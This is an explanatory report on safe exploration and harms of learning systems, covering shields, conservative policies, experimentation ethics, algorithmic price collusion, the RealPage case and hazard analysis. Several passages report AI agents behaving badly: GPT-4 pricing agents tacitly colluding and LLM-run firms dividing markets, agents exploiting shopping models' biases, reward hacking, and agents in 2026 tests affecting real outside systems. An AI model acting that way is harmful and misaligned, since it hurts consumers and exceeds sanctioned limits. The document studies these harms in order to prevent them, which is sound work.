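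In Pranger and Könighofer's experiments, an agent crossed a grid with slippery tiles next to lava. The shielded agent, with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, entered the lava only a few times during training, while an unshielded agent learned to do the task reasonably well but kept falling in. In a second grid, an opponent tried to catch the agent. With a threshold of zero and the assumption that the opponent might do anything, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to escape reliably. Both grids are small artificial worlds, and the software generates their models automatically. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that building a model can otherwise take considerable effort and that their current method works only for small state spaces.

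Researchers are trying to reduce how much a designer must know. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the relevant probabilities from data and has a high-confidence safety guarantee during and after training. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of future risk instead of a model, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. The estimate is likely to be worst early in training, and the study leaves safety during that period to future work.

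Frequent blocking can also disrupt learning. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), training became unstable when a safety controller often took over from the learner, probably because the data kept switching between two very different ways of acting. For many adaptive systems, the main obstacle to using a shield is modeling how the environment will respond. An engineer can describe how a robot skids, but nobody can list every way a person might react to a chatbot's advice. A shield can still enforce simple rules without a complete model, such as a maximum drug dose.

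### Small departures from an acceptable policy

Many organisations already have a policy that works acceptably, and can let a learning system depart from it gradually. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) expresses this as a limit on lost reward that applies at every round:

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × the total that the old policy would have earned.

Suppose the old policy earns 1 each round and α is 5%. After 19 ordinary rounds, the system can run one experiment that might earn nothing, because a total of 19 is still 95% of the 20 that the old policy would have earned. The basic version needs to know the old policy's expected reward, though an extension estimates it. The limit applies to the total reward rather than to each person's, so one user could still bear the whole loss. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the problem is much harder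 when actions also change later situations. In that case, an experiment that loses little reward at first may leave the system in a worse position for many rounds.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how much more often a new policy can take each action than the old one did. For an action *a* in situation *x*, they make the new probability proportional to

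min(π<sub>new</sub>(*a* | *x*), β × π<sub>old</sub>(*a* | *x*)).

A small β keeps the system close to the old policy, and a large one lets it follow the new policy. The following example uses invented harm rates and β = 2.

| Option | Harm rate | Old policy | New policy | New policy with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 2% | 9% | 30% | 45% |
| C | 10% | 1% | 50% | 5% |
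| Average harm | | 1.18% | 5.8% | 1.9% |

For option C, the smaller of 50% and 2 × 1% is 2%. The three capped values add to 40%, so dividing each by 0.4 gives the last column. If the designer tolerates 2% harm, the new policy is too risky on its own but acceptable with the limit. In practice nobody knows the harm rates exactly, so the method estimates harm from earlier data, adds a safety margin, and raises β only while the estimate stays within the tolerance.

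The guarantee is that average harm will exceed the tolerance by at most a small amount, which depends on how much β would change if one record were different. It requires an old policy that really is acceptable, known action probabilities for both policies and a stable mix of situations. It doesn't ensure that any particular person will be safe. The theory assumes exact weights for the earlier data, but the software approximates them.

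Prinster and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems that imitate the design of biological molecules. The share of unusable designs soon rose above 80% without the limit, but they could keep it near their chosen level when they applied the limit. Moderate limits also slightly improved the final designs, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommender in which the comparison methods broke the safety limit in all 30 runs when they could choose new items. A cautious method that tried more new items only when it had enough safety margin broke the limit in none of its runs.

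A system can also return to its old policy in the middle of a task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds the harm so far to a pessimistic forecast of the harm still to come if the system takes the new action and then returns to the old policy. Suppose the limit is 25, the harm so far is 15, and later harm is not discounted. If the forecast is 8, the total is 23 and the new action can go ahead. If the forecast is 12, the total is 27 and the old policy takes over.

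Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average-cost limit holds in every training episode. This guarantee is much stronger than that of ordinary constrained training, but it depends on a safe old policy, a model with accurate uncertainty estimates, and known limits on how abruptly the environment can change. They report that their method was safer and performed better than competing methods in simulations, and they also tested it on real hardware.

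### When exploration on people is justified

Clinical trials also expose people to treatments whose effects are uncertain, and medicine has set conditions for this. Doctors should be unsure which treatment is better. Participants learn about the risks and can refuse or leave. An ethics committee reviews the plan beforehand, and in larger trials independent experts often watch the results and can recommend stopping early. A trial also has a planned end, while a bandit algorithm may keep experimenting for as long as the product exists.

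Adding up benefits and harms cannot replace these conditions, because in a large service the total benefits of exploration nearly always exceed the total harms. Suppose a service makes one decision for each of 10,000 people a day, and its current policy harms 5% of them. It tests ten alternatives on 1,000 people each. Nine of them harm 8%, and one harms 2%. The tests harm 240 more people than the current policy would have, but switching everyone to the best alternative then prevents 300 harms a day. Total harm is lower within a day of the switch, but that does little for the people harmed in the tests, who may never learn that they took part.

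The consent a designer needs should depend on how severe and reversible the harm could be. Few readers would want a consent form before a news site tests a headline. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain has a much stronger claim to know that the answer is an experiment, and a general clause in the terms of service isn't enough to inform them. Asking for consent can also skew the data, because groups whose members refuse more often will be under-represented.

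Refusing to explore can be unfair too. In the hiring study, exploration would have given far more Black and Hispanic applicants an interview. An extra interview does an applicant little harm, so this exploration is easy to defend. But a loan to someone who is likely to default can leave them in debt. The lender that approved every application for three weeks gained valuable data but could have harmed some borrowers.

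A passenger can agree to ride in a car that is still learning, but nearby pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk and can't opt out. Developers therefore have good reason to do risky exploration in simulations or on closed tracks first. This protects bystanders only if the system's actions stay inside the test. In 2026, AI companies reported that agents in tests or training had affected real outside systems.

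## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

When a shop's pricing algorithm tries a new price, a rival's algorithm may react, and each then learns from what the other did, so each becomes part of the other's environment. Many learning methods assume that the same action in the same situation keeps having the same average result, which is no longer true when the rival is also learning. An algorithm may learn in March that a price cut wins customers, but by April the rival's algorithm may have learned to match the cut. The main worry is that both will settle on prices above the competitive level, even though nobody programmed them to avoid competing.

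### How two sellers can keep a price high without agreeing

Suppose two shops each buy a product for $7 and can sell it for $9 or $10. Together they have 100 customers a week, who split evenly if the prices are equal. Otherwise, 90 go to the cheaper shop.

| Weekly profit | Shop B charges $10 | Shop B charges $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A charges $10 | A $150, B $150 | A $30, B $180 |
| Shop A charges $9 | A $180, B $30 | A $100, B $100 |

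A shop that considers only the current week earns more at $9 whatever its rival charges, so competition leads both to charge $9 and earn $100 each. But suppose each shop follows a simple rule: charge $10 if last week's prices were equal, and $9 if they differed. If A cuts its price to $9, it earns $180 that week. The next week both shops charge $9 and A earns $100, and then both return to $10. A makes $280 over the two weeks instead of $300. Cutting the price every week is no better, because A would alternate between $180 and $100.

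Let δ be the value to a shop of a dollar earned next week, compared with a dollar now. The price cut pays only if

180 + 100δ > 150 + 150δ,

which means δ < 0.6. Shops that care more than that about next week will stay at $10, and their customers will pay $100 a week more in total. Economists call this tacit collusion. It depends on punishing price cuts and then returning to the high price, so a high price alone doesn't prove it.

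### Algorithms that found such a rule themselves

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether algorithms would discover such strategies by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table of scores *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the pair of prices from the previous period and *a* is a price it could charge now. After charging *a* and earning a profit π, it updates that one score:

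new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × the highest *Q* in *s*′].

Here *s*′ is the new pair of prices, and α sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The last term makes retaliation next period count against a price cut today. If both shops in the example follow their rule and δ is 0.95, the scores after a week of equal prices are 3,000 for charging $10 and 2,982.50 for cutting to $9.

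In the basic simulation, two firms sold similar products that cost 1 to supply, and each chose among 15 prices. The competitive price was about 1.47. The algorithms began by choosing at random and experimented less as time passed. They could not communicate, and they had no information about the market beyond past prices and their own profits. The researchers measured the result as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

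The average gain was between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation.

To find out why neither algorithm undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other algorithm cut its own price by about 13% in response, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first algorithm's long-run profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both algorithms went below the imposed price, which fits punishment better than a simple drift back to normal prices.

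The gain shrank when coordination was harder, but it seldom disappeared.

| Simulated market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Two firms that give future profits little weight (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The last row supports the punishment explanation, because retaliation is a weak deterrent to a firm that hardly values future profits. Algorithms with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, and they also made only modest gains. Part of those gains arose because the list of 15 prices did not include the exact competitive price.

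### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in behaviour typical of software, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widespread.

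Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. For example, a station might adopt it because a new housing estate has brought more customers. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption at each station, since headquarters' decisions depend less on local conditions.

Margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. In a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues reported that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. If the software had just forecast demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The pattern fits two algorithms adjusting to each other, but it does not show that they learned to punish price cuts. Software that always matches a rival's cut within minutes would also make cutting pointless,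 without learning anything. Another possible cause is a shared supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the research, discusses the concern that a software provider could act as a hub for collusion among its customers.

### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without first playing hundreds of thousands of rounds, because its training has already exposed it to ideas about business and competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 in a simulated market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The model's parameters stayed fixed, and the agents adapted by reading their own notes and a record of earlier prices and profits. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small, harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions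 substantially affected how high prices went. The researchers also found evidence that the agents avoided price cuts partly out of concern about price wars.

Sellers can also limit competition by dividing a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) takes up an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to supply. Although the firms could not communicate directly, those with a lasting memory came to specialize in different goods, which reduced competition between them. The same study cites Affonso (2026), in which a platform and its sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of the language models that shopped for consumers. Harmful coordination can therefore involve firms that are not direct competitors.

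These experiments are simulations, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The results also depend on how the instructions are worded, so it is hard to predict how a newer model would behave under a particular company's instructions.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the learning takes too long to matter. With mid-range settings, the algorithms of Calvano and colleagues needed about 850,000 periods to settle. German petrol prices change about once an hour, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), and at that rate the algorithms would take 97 years to settle.

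Calvano and colleagues reply that profits started to rise long before the algorithms settled, and that a firm could train its software in simulation first. They tested the second idea by pairing trained algorithms with new opponents. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what an algorithm had learned worked only with its original opponent. But the gain recovered quickly, and the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* shows that a more advanced class of algorithms can learn collusive pricing much faster, though only in some runs.

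Critics also argue that high prices may result from poor exploration. Suppose shop A tries $9 only in weeks when B happens to be trying it too. A earns $100 each time, scores $9 below $10, and stops experimenting before it tries $9 while B charges $10, which would earn it $180. Customers keep paying $10 even though neither shop threatens to punish the other for cutting its price. Q-learning is prone to such errors because it updates only the score of the price it has just charged. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites simulations in which Asker and colleagues traced high prices to this feature, using algorithms with no memory of past prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews a study in which Q-learning algorithms that explored enough did not collude.

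The forced price cuts are the best answer to this objection, because the algorithms reacted to them in a way that a simple mistake would not produce. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, both algorithms were also responding optimally to each other at their usual prices in about half of the runs, and were usually close to doing so in the rest. The researchers add that firms would soon abandon software that priced badly. Still, the algorithms rarely had an optimal response to every possible pair of prices, and *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rates the experiment as only "weak positive" evidence.

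It is also unclear how closely these simulations resemble real pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is common in commercial pricing and describes a study in which collusion broke down when algorithms moved from their training environment to a different market. Two firms may also use different methods, and in an experiment that *Algorithmic collusion* reviews, a faster learner exploited a slower one instead of colluding with it. The simulations show that algorithms can learn to coordinate, and the German study gives some evidence that real prices can rise in a similar way, but neither estimates how common this is.

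### RealPage and the sharing of rivals' data

The most important American case involves RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the Department of Justice alleges that the software used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy. It also alleges that RealPage designed features to align prices, such as "guardrails" that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up. Software that receives rivals' confidential data does not need to learn from their reactions over many rounds, because one supplier can guide all the landlords' rents.

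The settlement stops RealPage from using competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents, with narrow exceptions. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Any limits on recommended increases and decreases must be symmetrical, landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

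Renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and many landlords. On 15 October 2026, a judge in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 property companies, which deny breaking the law (Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*). Realtid reports that the agreements do not cover RealPage and that the case against it continues, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the lawsuit as settled.

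### What the law covers

American antitrust law mainly prohibits agreements between competitors, so sellers whose algorithms independently learn to keep prices high might not be breaking it. Limits on the use of confidential data would not necessarily stop such algorithms either. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a landlord also involved in the RealPage case, bars the company's own software from pooling different owners' nonpublic data. But it treats advertised rents as public, and the algorithms in the Calvano experiment needed only their rivals' visible prices.

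California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to all industries. It prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade. It also prohibits coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. A common pricing algorithm is one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, whether or not the data are public. New York's law took effect in December 2025 and covers only residential rents. It targets software that recommends rents by collecting and analysing data from several landlords, and it can also make landlords liable for following the recommendations. Neither law clearly covers two sellers that run separate software and have no agreement.

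In January 2024, U.S. Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have banned pricing algorithms that can help companies collude by using competitors' nonpublic data. The bill would also have created an audit tool for law enforcement, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024).

European Union law has a similar gap. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, but it allows firms to adapt independently to their rivals' behavior. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, competitors can break this rule by exchanging sensitive data through a shared algorithm. Article 101 probably doesn't cover coordination that separate algorithms learn from public prices without any contact between the firms.

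### What a seller can test before use

A seller can repeat the forced price cut in simulation before it uses an algorithm on customers.

1. Train the algorithm against a copy of itself and against other kinds of pricing software until prices settle.
2. Force the rival to cut its price for one period, then let it price freely again.
3. Record how far the algorithm cuts its own price, how long it takes to return, and whether the rival loses money overall.

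Matching a rival's price cut is normal competition. A response is more suspicious if the algorithm cuts its price below the level that would earn it the most in that period and then returns to the earlier high price.

Another test can help distinguish strategy from poor learning. In the shop example, the seller can let its algorithm explore again while the rival's price stays fixed at $10. If the algorithm had avoided price cuts because of retaliation, it should now learn to charge $9 and earn $180. If it stays at $10, it probably has not explored enough. The seller can also retrain the algorithm without any record of past prices. If its prices then fall to near the competitive level, the high prices probably depended on its ability to react to rivals.

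These tests need several opponents and long runs. The rematched algorithms looked fairly competitive at first, with a profit gain of about 20%, so they could have passed a short test. If the software uses a language model, the seller should also repeat the tests with differently worded instructions. The seller should also list every source of data the software uses, because simulated price cuts will not reveal whether a supplier is sharing rivals' confidential data.

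If an algorithm fails, the seller can change what it learns from. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* proposes adding a penalty to the Q-learning update to reduce collusive pricing, but the right size of penalty depends on the market. The larger difficulty is that sellers profit from high prices, so they have little commercial reason to look for this fault or fix it. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition agencies and courts could subpoena suspect algorithms and test them in a close simulation of the industry.

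## Finding harmful behaviour before release

A developer can look for many of the harms described so far before releasing the system. It makes sense to start on paper, where a design is easy to change, and then move to simulations, old data and tests of the finished product.

A hypothetical job site gets about 200 applications for each opening. Its software ranks them, and the recruiter sees only the top 20. The site records which of those 20 applicants the recruiter invites to an interview, and each month it retrains the software to predict invitations.

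### Drawing the learning cycle

The designer first follows one decision around the whole cycle, noting whom each step affects and what the site learns from it.

| Step | People affected | What the site records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software puts an applicant in the top 20 | Applicant, recruiter | Whether the recruiter sends an invitation | How well the applicant would do the job |
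| The software leaves an applicant out | Applicant | The application | Whether the recruiter would have sent an invitation |
| The recruiter chooses whom to invite | Applicant, employer | The choice | The reason for it |
| The site retrains the software | Next month's applicants | Accuracy on past invitations | People who have stopped applying |

The site gets no outcome for 180 of every 200 applicants, so it could keep underrating some of them indefinitely. An invitation is also an imperfect proxy for an applicant's suitability, because it partly reflects the recruiter's tastes. Job performance would be a better signal, but it takes months to observe and is available for even fewer people.

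The designer then asks who could gain by influencing the data. Applicants may copy phrases from successful applications, and a firm that writes CVs may sell those phrases to hundreds of clients. A recruiter who has already picked a friend for the job may invite four others to make the process look fair, and the site will treat all five invitations as honest judgments. Lambert and colleagues describe a similar incentive for news editors, who may write more sensational headlines when a recommender rewards clicks.

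### Two ways to search for failures

Safety engineers have systematic methods for searching such a drawing. One of the oldest is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied to an image generator in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023). The analyst lists the steps of a process and the ways each could fail, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a priority number. The scores below are invented.

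| Step | Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record results | The site counts applicants nobody saw as rejected | 7 | 8 | 8 | 448 |
| Read the CV | The software ignores foreign qualifications | 6 | 5 | 6 | 180 |
| Show the list | Recruiters can see applicants' medical records | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Retrain | The program crashes and the old version stays in use | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

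The leak of medical records has the highest severity but ranks third because the formula lets a low likelihood offset its severity. A designer should also review the most severe failures separately, especially as the scores are often guesses.

FMEA examines one step at a time, so it can miss harms that arise when every step works as intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, looks at how the parts control one another. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe four stages, which the job site could follow like this:

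1. **Losses and hazards.** One loss is that a suitable person never gets an interview. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a loss, such as software that ranks suitable applicants from one group lower than others. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint: suitable applicants should have similar chances of reaching the top 20, whatever their group.
2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws who or what controls each process, and what information comes back. Engineers control retraining, for example, but they get no information about how suitable the excluded applicants were.
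3. **Unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks how each action could cause a hazard if someone omitted it, did it wrongly or did it at the wrong time.
4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst looks for causes of each unsafe action and changes the design to prevent them. The analysis then starts again, because a new safeguard can fail too.

The third stage might give these results for one action, releasing the newly retrained version.

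| Problem with the action | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitted | The site keeps a version that it knows undervalues part-time work |
| Wrong | The site releases a version that ranks older applicants too low |
| Too early | The release goes ahead before staff have compared results by group |
| Too late | The correction of a known fault waits for the next monthly update |

In one possible loss scenario for the early release, the update starts automatically at midnight on the last day of the month, but the test results arrive the next morning. The remedy is to hold the new version until a named person approves it. FMEA might miss this problem, since the retraining program, the tests and the release program would all be working correctly.

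### What hazard analysis has found

Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to three stages of their image generator: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and an artist's use of the finished product. They listed 47 ways a step could fail and 47 unsafe control actions, with some overlap. Both methods identified the risk that a filter for removing non-English text would also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalized groups. Only STPA identified the risk that the ethics team would deliver its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

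The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis of one stage. That excludes the time spent gathering information, which included three 90-minute workshop sessions with 15 artists and interviews with eight industry experts. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They also note that such an analysis is hard to validate because the failures it predicts have not happened yet.

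Language models can produce much longer lists. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help analyse a simple app that recommends walking trails. They identified 20 kinds of people or organisations with an interest in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The model could analyse all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. The researchers say they would not otherwise have anticipated the hazard that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

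A long list of hazards can still omit an important one. Hong and colleagues illustrated their method on one app and did not compare their list with harms that later occurred. A stronger test would give analysts the original designs of products whose later failures are known, and count how many of those failures they predict. The analysts must not know about the failures beforehand, which is hard to ensure with a language model that may have read about them in training. Hong and colleagues also designed safeguards for only three of the 50 hazards. When they analysed those safeguards, they found that nothing in their monitoring plan ensured that an operator would keep checking the dashboard.

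The evidence on learning systems in general is also limited. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed 31 papers because it was unclear how well the adapted versions of STPA worked or how widely they applied.

For adaptive systems, an STPA analysis should also consider how the system and its use may change. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, analysed three AI systems, including one under development in Canada that uses reinforcement learning to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes. They found that retraining, updates or wider use can outpace a system's safeguards. STPA does not usually consider this danger because analysts have mostly applied it to systems with fixed capabilities. On the job site, for example, engineers might keep using a test written for warehouse jobs after the software starts ranking nurses. The researchers also warn that a system's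 role can change. A hospital may introduce a warning system as advice but later require doctors to follow it, so that the software is effectively making the decision.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that a company start with a pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks, and later analyses can reuse much of the first one. For a monthly update, the job site could keep its original diagram and re-examine only the parts that the update affects.

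### Reward Reports

A hazard analysis depends on assumptions that may stop being true after release, such as that recruiters read all 20 applications. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* proposes a six-part document that records a system's objective and the assumptions behind it. The designer writes the first version before release and revises it for as long as the system is in use.

| Part | Example for the job site |
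|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the software, who answers questions and when this reward applies |
| Optimization intent | The reward is an invitation. Staff also monitor differences between age groups |
| Institutional interface | Rejected applicants can ask a person to review their application |
| Implementation | The site retrains monthly and excludes applicants whom no recruiter saw |
| Evaluation | The site tested 24 simulated months, but with invented applicants |
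| System maintenance | Staff review the report every six months, or sooner if a trigger occurs |

The second part separates performance metrics, which the designer uses to train or tune the system, from oversight metrics, which people monitor but which are not part of the reward. The designer must explain why each oversight metric is excluded. For example, the job site may lack reliable age data for most applicants but be able to check a small sample.

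A trigger is an event that requires an early review. The job site could review its software whenever suitable applicants over 55 reach the top 20 less than 80% as often as suitable younger ones. Human assessors would rate a monthly sample to check this. The template also suggests giving a defined group of affected people the power to demand an audit. Setting the trigger before release makes it harder for a manager to decide later that a 30% gap is acceptable.

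The report ends with a changelog, which records each update, the reason for it and what the designers learned. Suppose the site starts counting only invitations sent within a week in March, and its ranking of nurses gets worse in April, perhaps because hospitals take longer than that to reply. The changelog would help an engineer connect the two. A series of model cards, which describe individual versions of a model, would not necessarily record why the designers made the change or what they expected to happen.

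The main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta designed to improve from users' feedback and released in August 2022. The researchers worked with its designers on a report that includes questions about how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who can veto its public operation. This example shows that the template leads to useful questions about a real product, but not that completing it prevents harm.

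Gilbert and colleagues also expect the reports to help courts decide who is responsible when a system causes harm. They link reward hacking to liability, particularly to whether the harm was foreseeable. That gives companies a reason to take the reports seriously, but it could also discourage them from recording every failure they foresee.

### Simulating many rounds of retraining

A designer can use a simulation to find out where the assumptions in a report lead. For the job site, it could work as follows:

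1. Create artificial applicants whose suitability the designer knows, and artificial recruiters who choose among them.
2. Rank the applicants and let the recruiters send invitations.
3. Keep only the records that the real site would have.
4. Retrain the software on those records, and let the applicants react to their results.
5. Repeat this for 24 months, then compare the outcome with that of a version that never changes.

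In the third step, it is easy to let the simulated software learn the outcomes of all 200 applicants by mistake, instead of only 20. The simulation will then not show the problem. The designer, however, should look at all 200, including the suitable people the software left out.

Google released ML-fairness-gym, free software for such studies. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), it includes simulations of lending, college admissions, vaccine allocation and the monitoring of sites for incidents. Earlier researchers had studied one lending model only over the short term. D'Amour and colleagues used the software to extend that model to many rounds, as Srinivasan (2020) explains in *ML-fairness-gym*. Applicants' credit scores still depend on whether they repay, and the bank sets a minimum score for a loan.

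One of their simulated banks followed a rule called equality of opportunity. Among applicants who would repay, it approved the same share of each group in every round. The researchers found that the shares still differed between groups over the whole simulation.

| | Group A: would repay | Group A: approved | Group B: would repay | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 300 | 150 (50%) |
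| Year 2 | 300 | 240 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Both years | 400 | 290 (72.5%) | 400 | 230 (57.5%) |

The bank treats the groups equally each year, but most of group B applies in the year when loans are hard to get. The yearly figures better measure whether the bank treated applicants equally when they applied, while the total shows that group B got less credit. If group B applied early because its members had urgent debts, the total may matter more.

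A lending rule designed to be fair can also lower the credit scores of the people it is meant to help. Suppose a repayment raises a borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by two. To equalize approval rates, the bank starts lending to people in the poorer group who have a 55% chance of repaying. Each of these loans changes the borrower's score by 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 2 = −0.35 points on average. The group gets more loans now, but its average score falls, which may make later loans harder to get. A test that covers only the first round of lending would detect the increase in loans but miss this harm.

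The same fairness rule may help in one setting and do harm in another, according to a study accepted at NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, and quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*. The study describes a "leg-up" effect, in which acceptance gives people resources to improve, and a "lack of motivation" effect, in which easier acceptance reduces their incentive to do so. Imposing fairness helps only if the leg-up effect is stronger. A designer can simulate either case, but needs evidence about real people to know which one applies.

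### Errors in simulated people

The job site faces the same difficulty with applicants who give up. Suppose suitable applicants from one group reach the top 20 in 8% of cases, compared with 10% for everyone else, and as a result 4% of the group's remaining applicants stop applying each month. After 24 months only 38% of the group remain, although every monthly test shows the same two-point gap. This result depends almost entirely on the monthly loss, which the designer may have guessed. If the loss is 1%, 79% remain, and if it is 8%, only 14% do.

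In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate such departures in lending, where applicants may leave after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happened to their peers. Letting applicants leave is more realistic than assuming a fixed population, but the data are synthetic. Creager (2019) observes that papers in this field usually propose a model of how people react, expose unfairness in it and then offer a policy to reduce that unfairness. Such a policy may work only if people react as the model assumes. Creager recommends drawing causal graphs, diagrams of which factors influence which, so that other people can see and challenge the assumptions.

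A designer should vary every uncertain assumption and report where the result changes, because a safeguard that works only when 1% of applicants leave each month is not ready for release. This includes assumptions about data, such as the Baltimore simulation's reliance on recorded crimes.

Language models can simulate applicants who write letters, ask questions and complain, which a simple formula can't do. But their fluency may hide errors. Suppose 30% of real applicants give up after a rejection and 70% apply again. If a model always produces the most likely reaction, all its simulated applicants will apply again, and the simulation will show no decline in applications. Instructing the model to simulate a 60-year-old warehouse worker doesn't solve this, since it may produce a stereotype. If the same model also ranks the applications, it may favour writing like its own.

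The instructions given to simulated users can also determine the result in advance, as when Williams and colleagues set up some simulated users to reward harmful advice. Before relying on simulated applicants, the job site should check whether they respond to a past event, such as the shortening of its application form, as real applicants did. The simulated applicants should match both the average reaction and the spread of reactions within each group of real applicants.

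### Estimating a new policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation avoids simulated people by using records of real ones. It estimates how a new policy would perform from data collected under an older one. The basic method gives more weight to records of actions that the new policy would take more often:

estimated average result = (1/*n*) × the sum of *w*<sub>i</sub> × *r*<sub>i</sub>,

where *w*<sub>i</sub> = π<sub>new</sub>(*a*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>) / π<sub>old</sub>(*a*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>).

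Here *n* is the number of records, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the situation in record *i*, *a*<sub>i</sub> is the action the old policy took, and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the result. Each π is the probability that a policy takes that action in that situation.

Suppose the old software gave the last place in the top 20 to an industry newcomer in a random 5% of openings, and to an experienced applicant in the rest. The new version would give that place to a newcomer 50% of the time. The site has 10,000 records.

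| Person in last place | Records | Invitations | Weight | Weighted invitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 500 | 60 (12%) | 0.50/0.05 = 10 | 600 |
| Experienced applicant | 9,500 | 760 (8%) | 0.50/0.95 = 0.526 | 400 |

The weighted invitations add up to 1,000, so the new policy's estimated invitation rate is 10%, compared with 8.2% under the old one.

This estimate is less certain than 10,000 records would suggest, because half of its weight falls on just 500 of them. A common measure of the information that remains is the effective sample size:

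(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to 500 × 100 + 9,500 × 0.277, or about 52,600, so the effective sample size is 10,000²/52,600, or about 1,900. The margin of error is about ±1.5 percentage points, compared with ±0.6 for 10,000 records from the new policy. If a tenth of the records of each kind concern applicants over 55, the effective sample size for that group is only about 190.

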